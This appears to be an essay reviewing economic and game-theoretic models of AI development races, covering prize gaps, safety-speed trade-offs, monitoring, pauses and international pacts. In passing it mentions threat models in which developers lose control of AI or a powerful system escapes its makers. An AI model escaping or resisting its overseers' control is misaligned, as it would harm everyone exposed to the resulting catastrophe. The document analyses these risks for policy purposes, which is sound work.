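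Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI could not remove external obstacles by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the harm from delaying its replacement is well known. The argument is persuasive for air traffic control but less so for AI research, where the main external obstacles are chips and the time experiments take, and where the people who must change their habits are AI researchers.

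Slow early effects would not settle whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, either. The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI belongs with past technologies from the claim that its impacts arrive gradually. Exponential growth also looks gradual at first. The evidence about electricity shows how slowly people reorganise their work around a tool, but we can learn little from it about a tool that might do the reorganising, or the research, itself. Computers calculated and PCR copied DNA, but people decided what to calculate and which DNA to copy. AI agents still make such decisions badly, so for now they resemble the older tools more than AI Futures Project's forecast implies. They will resemble them less if their judgement improves.

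### Where every precedent fails

An AI developer that built automated researchers could make as many copies of them as its chips allowed. Winning an earlier race never gave the winner more researchers. After building the atomic bomb in 1945, the United States still had to train each new physicist, and the Soviet Union could train its own.

Unlike the Manhattan Project, today's AI companies also sell their rivals access to the technology they are racing to improve. A programmer at one company can pay to use another's model. This makes catching up easier than it was in 1945, as long as the leaders keep selling their best models.

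It may also be unclear when anyone has won an AI race. Everybody could see a Moon landing, and the first Soviet nuclear test left radioactive dust that American aircraft collected. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people might not know whether somebody had built AGI, even after the fact, because the idea is so vague. A competitor could then keep racing after it had won, or stop because it wrongly believed it had lost.

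The winner of an AI race might also be in as much danger as the loser. In 1942 some of the physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, which would have killed their own side along with the enemy. They calculated how fast the burning air would lose heat, concluded that the fire could not sustain itself, and carried on. Nobody has been able to do a comparable calculation for an AI that improves itself.

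## How does the prize change what competing developers do?

The prize gap is the difference between what a developer gets by winning a race and what it gets by losing. When the gap is small, the developer has little reason to hurry or take risks. The gap can be small even when the technology is enormously valuable.

### A contest between two rivals

Suppose two developers compete for a new technology, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. Winning is worth *W* and losing is worth *L*. If a developer spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, it can expect

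$$L+(W-L)\frac{x}{x+y}-x.$$

One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises expected winnings by (*W* − *L*)*y*/(*x* + *y*)². When both developers have spent as much as is worthwhile, these are equal, which gives

$$x=y=\frac{W-L}{4}.$$

So each developer spends a quarter of the prize gap.

| Winning is worth | Losing is worth | Prize gap | Each spends | Each can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 85 |
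| 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | −100 | 200 | 50 | −50 |

The winner's prize is the same in every row, but in the last row losing is a disaster, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser. Both developers then spend to avoid losing as well as to win, and they spend so much that each would have been better off if the technology had never been possible.

A research accelerator intensifies a race when the winner keeps the gains and calms it when they spread. Most of the value of PCR went to laboratories outside Cetus, the company that invented it, so other biotechnology companies lost little by not inventing it themselves. An AI that speeds up every field could have both effects at once. Developers that lost the race would still benefit if the AI found a cancer drug that every country could buy, but not if it found a better way to train its own successor and the winner kept the method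 secret.

Competitors act on the prize gap they believe exists, and they may be wrong about it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that being months behind on AGI could mean being behind permanently. Anyone who believes this is in roughly the situation shown in the bottom row of the table. So far, followers have caught up with each new model within months, which suggests that the prize gap is smaller, at least until AI does most of the research.

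### Patent races and the race after the next one

Economists have studied similar contests as patent races since the 1970s. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm's spending buys it some chance per year of making a discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. If doubling a firm's spending doubles its yearly chance, the firm's chance of winning is again its share of total spending, but here higher total spending also brings the discovery sooner. One firm with a 10% yearly chance would need about ten years on average, and two such firms would need about five.

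Later models describe how competitors behave during the race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try hardest when they are close together. A small head start might even end the race at once. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that a follower should give up if the leader can guarantee that it stays ahead to the end, but competes hard if it has some way to jump in front.

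These models disagree so much that they give little guidance on their own. Thompson and Kuhn note that the models' predictions depend heavily on starting positions, market power and what the firms know. Experiments support only some of these predictions. In *Racing with uncertainty*, the economist Daniel Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model and found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. But Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players tried hardest when they were level. If firms behave the same way, the present race between frontier developers should be intense because it is so close.

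A single patent has a limited value and eventually expires. A research accelerator can also help its owner win the next race. For instance, suppose an invention is worth 20 in itself, and a second race for a prize of 100 comes after it. If the invention is an ordinary product, both rivals have an even chance in the second race whoever won the first. The prize gap in the first race is 20, and each rival spends 5. If the invention is a research accelerator that gives its owner an 80% chance of the second prize and leaves the loser with 20%, the gap is 20 + 60 = 80, and each spends 20. (This leaves out what they will spend on the second race.)

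John Vickers's thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, includes a model of such a sequence of races. Possible outcomes include increasing dominance, in which the same firm keeps winning, and action and reaction, in which the lead keeps changing hands. The lead in public rankings of AI models has kept changing hands since 2024. If research-accelerating AI led to increasing dominance, developers would have the most reason to race before anyone had it, because afterwards the losers' chance of winning later races might be too small to justify the expense.

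### Skill, safety and information

The only cost of effort considered so far is money. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), competitors get ahead by being less careful.

Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first AI. If its safety level is 0.7, the AI succeeds with probability 70% and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", but it is also the difference in prize between winning safely and losing to a rival whose AI succeeds. When μ is large, skill matters more than recklessness, since giving up all safety adds at most 1 to a team's score.

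Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ times that amount. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

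(If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety.) Halving either the prize gap or the number of teams therefore doubles safety, until safety reaches its maximum.

When teams instead know how skilled everyone is, the most skilled team wins as long as it is not so careful that it tempts the runner-up to overtake it. Suppose the leader has a safety level of *s* and a skill advantage of Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ lower. It would then succeed with probability *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of being safe if *e* = 1 and a 60% chance if *e* = 0.5.

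These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. This is because only unskilled teams cut corners in that case, and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat four others.

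Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't be careful without endangering its lead. When skill matters little and enmity is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. Ignorance about the German atomic bomb project gave the Americans a reason to hurry, but their situation differed from the model's. Teams in the model know the odds even when they don't know their own position, whereas the Americans had no reliable odds and prepared for the worst case.

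The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this is often false. Customers want AI that follows instructions and does not break things, so fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. Research on rare catastrophes does not attract customers in this way, and the paper treats reports that leading firms rush their tests for dangerous abilities as a sign that they neglect it. If this is right, a race could make AI products more reliable and also make a catastrophe more likely.

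### Why firms may race towards something they fear

A firm may join a race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, whoever builds it. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 60. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, because its expected payoff would be 30 − 50 = −20. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −50, while entering with an even chance of winning is worth 15 − 50 = −35. The firm therefore enters if entering costs less than 15.

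The catastrophe does not affect this choice because the firm suffers it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a winner-takes-all race, where a shared catastrophe of any size cancels out of each player's decision. But the size of the catastrophe does matter when a firm's choice changes the risk, for example because its entry makes a rival hurry or its restraint gives safety researchers another year.

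*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they race even though they expect a loss. Dziuda told the public policy school where she works that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

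When each firm gets more resources, AGI always comes sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the critical number. With few firms, the extra resources can make AGI safer, presumably because firms that expect to benefit from it want to survive to enjoy it. With many firms, they make it more dangerous. Limits on chips could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms and increase it when there are few. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest having fewer competitors and giving each more support, or having a government build AGI cautiously, which could make private firms more careful too.

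The model may also explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, yet still invest billions in the race. A firm may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down, because the firm would no longer have to keep up. Asking for the rule does not prove sincerity, since a firm that only wanted to keep out smaller rivals might ask for the same one.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, found that more competitors can reduce the danger. In its model, competitors engage in an activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises because there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless.

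The contest at the start of this section suggests how both results could be right. With *n* rivals and a prize gap of 100, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*². Two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while five spend 16 each, or 80 in total. Five rivals are more dangerous if the risk depends on their combined effort, but may be less dangerous if it depends on how far the boldest one goes. It is unclear which is true of AI, because every additional developer could lose control of a model, but the worst accident may come from whichever developer pushes furthest.

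### Gan's three racing developers

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled the race quantitatively in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). The model covers three developers during the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between making its AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Gan assumes that AI speeds up AI research and that total computing power doubles every six months.

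The model includes a state risk from having a capable AI in use and a step risk from training a better one. Safety knowledge builds up each month and reduces both risks, so going slower helps only if the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure.

When the three developers race, they put half of their computing power into capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the risk to about 6%. If they also had to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, the risk under the common rule would be about 4%.

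Two things make the developers go faster than the common rule would allow. The first is competition for commercial leadership, because the developer that arrives first takes customers from the others. The second is the shared hazard. One developer's speed creates a risk of disaster that all three developers bear, so each counts only a third of the hazard it adds.

Gan expresses this as the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) before a developer accepts it. For *N* racing developers, this hurdle is

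$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{impatience}}+\underbrace{(N-1)r}_{\text{shared hazard}}+\underbrace{\kappa(N-1)\pi}_{\text{contest}}.$$

The monthly discount rate *r* is 0.25%. The prize is a share π = 0.5 of everything the developers have at stake, and κ = 0.075 measures how much an early arrival helps, so a developer with a year's head start has 2.5 times the odds of a given rival. The three parts come to 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% in total. Under a common rule only the first part remains, because all developers arrive at the same time and together count the whole hazard. Developers would therefore accept delays under the rule that they would reject in a race.

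| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Removing the contest alone lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. But removing the shared hazard first lowers the contest's share of that reduction to 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of going faster, including the chance of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

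The inputs are all scenario assumptions, not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the risk of racing at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest explains only 44% of the improvement on average. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research. His model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make them race that fast, but provides no evidence that it really is that strong.

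Computing power grows about 3,000-fold over 69 months in the model, so a share of 0.06%, which looks like a complete halt, is by the end more than all the computing power the developers had at the start. The rule therefore amounts to waiting for years while safety research continues and chips accumulate, and holding developers and investors to such a plan would be hard. The version with at most a year's delay may be a better guide to what is politically possible, and it still leaves a 47% risk.

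Most of the benefit of waiting depends on how fast safety research is assumed to progress. Gan set the pace so that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, delay would only leave people exposed for longer, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses all human scientists, for instance because that AI can help control its successors. If that assumption is wrong, the 6% is too low.

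The race also uses up part of any improvement in safety. With safety research a quarter more productive, the risk at the original speed would be 63%. But racing developers then find it worthwhile to go faster, which puts the risk back up to 66%. If each one had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, they would spend all the rest on capability research, leaving nothing for customers and a 54% risk. (For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed.)

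### What if everyone published everything?

Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all of its capability findings. Nobody could then get ahead, so speed would no longer improve a developer's chance of winning. Each developer's research would also move all the others forward, creating a timing benefit for everyone along with the added risk, and the developer would weigh the two as the whole industry does.

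In terms of the opening contest, full publication makes the prize gap independent of effort. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information does not contradict this, because it concerns teams that learn one another's position but not one another's methods. A developer that discovers it is six months behind has a reason to cut corners, but if it receives the leader's methods at the same time, it is no longer behind.

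In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. A developer that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, and one that holds back its best ideas has a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would get the published findings too. Gan treats the danger as a loss of control over AI, but publishing everything would also help people who want to misuse it. For example, a free AI model has turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. So publication could reduce the danger from racing while increasing the danger from misuse.

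Investors might also pay for far fewer chips if they knew that every discovery would go straight to competitors. Gan's developers don't face this problem, because they already have their chips and one of them still wins the prize by luck when all arrive together. Buying fewer chips would slow AI down too, but it would also reduce the resources for safety research and useful applications.

### Do people race like this?

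In these models, competitors calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race for money. The researchers recruited 471 participants online. After some failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or dropped out, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

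Participants played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

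Neither of the two tests the researchers had planned in advance found an effect. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. It may have causes other than the lower risk, because 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

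The payoffs help explain why a 90% risk did not deter people. In a game of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright with only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 units. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7. Because the prize goes to whoever is even half a step ahead, a player gains by being slightly less careful than a careful rival.

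The researchers emphasise results from analyses they did not plan in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the chance that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe from, for example, 50% to about 65%. This effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned.

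The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

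The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Unsafe paid more in every round and only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose it without risking anything. But a developer that is far behind in the real race could still have an accident with its model that ruins it or harms everyone else.

A game like this can show that even people who are not especially fond of risk respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, but not how often companies do so. Companies have boards, customers, lawyers and reputations, and they can talk to one another, while these players were strangers competing for £2. The experiment also had no shared hazard, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The researchers didn't compare players with and without a rival, so the game can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due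 to competition.

A follow-up could directly test the effect of the prize gap by giving the loser 80 units instead of nothing. If people behaved like the rivals in the opening contest, they would put only a fifth as much effort into winning.

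## When would rivals slow down together?

A developer has more reason to slow down if its rivals will notice and slow down too. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues leave this out, because each competitor decides once and can't respond to the others. In 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in which firms watch each other and react.

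### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a top speed. Safety knowledge grows at a steady pace, slower than this top speed. Nobody is in danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety researchers can handle. Beyond that limit, each year carries some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

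Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the safety limit, and that the hazard beyond it is a constant λ a year. Let α be the yearly growth in a firm's profits from its own progress at top speed, β the yearly loss from its rival's progress at top speed, and *g* the pace of safety research as a share of top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year until disaster strikes. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β) a year, but there is no disaster. Racing is worth more to both of them if

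$$\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

Joint pacing can't last in that case, because either firm would gain by racing, whatever the other did.

Non-stop racing can't last if

$$\lambda>(1-g)\,\alpha.$$

β has no effect here because the rival races anyway. A firm slightly ahead that slows to the pace of safety research loses (1 − *g*)α of growth, but it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If the hazard is larger than the lost growth, the firm slows down even though its rival doesn't. Joint pacing is stable at such hazards, meaning neither firm gains by abandoning it alone.

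Between these two limits, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5% less than if it had raced too.

With invented values of 20% for α and 12% for β, the limits are as follows.

| Pace of safety research | Only racing is stable | Either is stable | Only pacing is stable |
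|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of top speed | Hazard below 4% a year | 4% to 10% | Above 10% |
| 80% of top speed | Below 1.6% | 1.6% to 4% | Above 4% |
| 90% of top speed | Below 0.8% | 0.8% to 2% | Above 2% |

If the hazard is 3% a year, firms race in the first row, could race or pace in the second, and pace in the third. Faster safety research lets firms advance faster without danger, so they gain less by racing.

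Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, because patient firms care more about the larger dangers late in a race. If the hazard is the same however far ahead capability gets, patience does not affect the limits.

A moderately dangerous technology could therefore turn out worse than a very dangerous one. In the first row, firms race when the hazard is 3%, which gives a 45% chance of disaster within 20 years, but they pace and run no risk when it is 12%. This depends on what firms believe the hazard is. If they think it is 3% when it is really 12%, they race, and the chance of disaster within 20 years is 91%.

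Joint pacing also depends on where the firms start. If capability is already far beyond the safety limit, waiting for safety research to catch up costs too much profit and involves too much risk, so the firms keep racing. The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that firms care only about their own profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace.

### How much secrecy can pacing survive?

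When either outcome is stable, the threat that both firms will race forever if one breaks away can keep both firms pacing. The threat is weaker if a firm can work on a new AI model in secret. In an extension of their analysis, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys the result, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks away can race during that delay before its rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it has built.

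With the invented values above and safety research at half of top speed, pacing survives any delay if the hazard is 10% a year or more. It survives a delay of nearly six years at 6%, about 17 months at 4.5%, and only three months at 4.1%. The better pacing is for firms than racing, the more secrecy they can tolerate.

AI developers already keep some of their best models to themselves for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could track these unreleased models so that others learn about them sooner.

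### Who stops first?

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had studied firms whose only choice is when to stop development for good. In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and each keeps earning from what it has built.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. Eventually, another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it adds, even if its rival stands still. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see it stop and do the same, for the same reason.

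Suppose instead that each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If a firm stops first, it loses customers to a rival that keeps improving, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing the technology. The firm that stops second keeps the progress it made in the meantime. Each firm therefore prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. A lack of news is only weak evidence that the rival is continuing, because the rival may have stopped without the news having arrived. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which both firms lose by continuing and each hopes the other will give in first.

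If news travels fast, the war of attrition between firms is short. A firm that holds out gains only the progress it can make during the delay in news, while every month of waiting harms both firms. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms' average overshoot past the stopping point shrinks towards zero as the delay does. If news travels very slowly, racing forever can be stable, but so can stopping.

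Slow news alone may do little harm. If the rates in Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example are read as yearly, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster each year, and news would have to take more than 15 years on average to arrive before racing forever became a stable outcome.

Distrust does far more damage. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. In the same example, the outcome then depends on the average delay.

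| Average delay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Racing forever is stable, and so is an immediate stop by every firm willing to stop |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Both firms race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can be worthwhile, so two firms willing to stop are less likely to race forever |

Better monitoring can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. When news is fairly fast, a firm loses little by waiting for proof, so no firm will stop without it. When news is very fast, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow. If the chance that the rival would ever stop is below about 5%, a firm won't stop first however fast the news is. That threshold is so low only because the technology in the example is so dangerous. If racing carried a 45% chance of disaster each year, the chance that the rival would stop would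 need to be at least 13%.

These results change if the danger continues after development stops, perhaps because the systems already in use remain dangerous. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which firms discount future profits, and λ′ the amount by which another year of development raises the yearly hazard. A firm then stops only if that year would raise its profits by less than

$$\frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda}.$$

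Suppose the discount rate is 5%, and another year of development raises profits by 20% and the yearly hazard by three percentage points. If the present hazard is 5%, profits would have to rise by more than 30% to justify continuing, so the firm stops. If the present hazard is 15%, they only have to rise by more than 15%, so the firm continues. The higher hazard makes the firm more willing to take risks because it has less expected future profit to lose. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* doesn't have this perverse result, presumably because safety research in its model eventually catches up with a firm that pauses.

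### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

States have sometimes persuaded others to give up a dangerous technology by offering them something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models such a bargain for AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

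In the model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, any of which may turn out to be transformative. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

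If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops competing, with or without a deal. If they are valuable enough, it keeps doing research however far behind it is, and a deal may then work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind prefers to try to overtake the leader. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race, so it does not share its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard refuses a deal when it is one discovery behind, both states agree when it is two behind, and the leader refuses when the gap is three or more.

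High stakes can make a pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in that example from 4 to 1, the leader refuses a pact at every gap. A large difference between the payoffs from winning and losing makes rivals compete harder in an open contest, but it also gives a leader who might lose a reason to bargain.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. A laggard that receives only money falls further behind as the leader advances, until it can no longer compete. The leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. *The IAEA Solution* avoids this problem because shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume the race.

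Stafford and Trager see a real example in the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of weapons, and other countries objected to forgoing them without getting anything in return. Several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade. The final treaty also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Civilian aid was only one reason for this restraint, since American allies also relied on American protection. Some historians doubt that the treaty was a trade of weapons for aid.

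### What could the owner of a research accelerator share?

A research accelerator seems well suited to such a pact because its owner can share new drugs, crops and materials without handing over the system. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could also compensate the laggard by letting it use a technology without learning how it works. But this may also be a weakness, because a country that relied on a rival's accelerator for its science could lose the ability to build its own, and the rival could then cut it off.

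A country that receives a finished discovery, such as the recipe for a drug, can keep it and start racing again. The leader therefore needs to offer a continuing flow of benefits, and the laggard needs to remain strong enough to punish the leader for cutting them off.

As one solution, Stafford and Trager suggest a simple rule that the leader hand over all research older than a set date. This keeps the lead constant in months, but if progress accelerated, the ratio of the leader's capability to the laggard's could grow until the laggard's threat to resume the race had little effect. The leader might then have to share newer work when sharing it was most dangerous.

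An older accelerator could also help the laggard do the research it had promised to give up. Civilian nuclear aid carried the same risk, and some studies found that countries that received it were more likely to pursue weapons. A pact would be easiest to enforce if the owner could share a tool that was useful in medicine or agriculture but of little help in AI research. A universal research accelerator would, by definition, help with AI research too.

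### Does it help to know how capable a rival is?

An inspector can tell a country whether its rival is keeping an agreement. Even without an agreement, information about a rival's strength may make a country more careful or more reckless.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model of safety and speed to races in which luck matters. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the performance levels of two states, the first state wins with probability

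$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_1-k_2)}}.$$

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead in performance is. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a state's performance. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20.

When states learn each other's capability, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, a race is safer when both capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, as long as *m* is below about 6. Above that, making capabilities public makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that even the smallest lead guarantees a win, which helps explain why openness looked so risky in their model.

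Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the danger of private information. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how many missiles his factories were producing, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But learning the truth did not end the build-up, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles.

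If automated research let the leading AI developer get further ahead, a small lead would matter much more than it has so far. Publishing exactly how close two developers were could then make both less careful, unless they also had an agreement that let each respond to what the other did.

### Stay ahead, stop together or threaten sabotage?

Some people want the United States to get far enough ahead that it could pause. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that authoritarian governments would build superintelligence if they could, so the democracies needed to stay in front. In his view, a lead of a year or two, unlike a lead of a month or two, would let them slow down at the most dangerous point and use the time for safety.

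Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that trying to reach superintelligence first would encourage both the United States and China to neglect safety, which could lead people to lose control of AI altogether. They also warn that the United States might lose the race, and that racing could start a war, because a country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might act hastily in a crisis, even if its fear was mistaken. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American push to get there first could provoke China into racing.

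Supporters of staying ahead can reply that a lead need not come from haste, since better protection against theft and limits on chip exports can both lengthen it. This is a good reply, but the leading country must still be willing to give up its lead when the time comes, and it may not be without some confidence in its rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader sometimes waits for the follower to catch up, but when the hazard is moderate, it waits only if it expects the follower to slow down too.

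In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that would lead a government to race to superintelligence also give it reasons not to. A government would race if it believed that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that its rivals knew this. But those rivals would then have reason to attack before it succeeded. A system that powerful could also escape its makers' control, or give whoever commands it the means to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that two rival governments face a problem of trust. Each would prefer joint restraint to winning a race, and would race mainly out of fear that the other will.

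This conclusion depends on how much a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone is worth 8, a country should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone is worth 12, it should race whatever its rival does.

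The main objection to *The Manhattan Trap* is that a government may believe in the military advantage and still think it can control the system and avoid a war. For that government, racing alone might be worth 12. Katzke and Futerman answer that the more decisive the advantage, the harder such confidence is to justify. A rival has more reason to attack if it expects to be powerless afterwards, and a more powerful system does more damage if its makers lose control of it. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because governments have often been overconfident.

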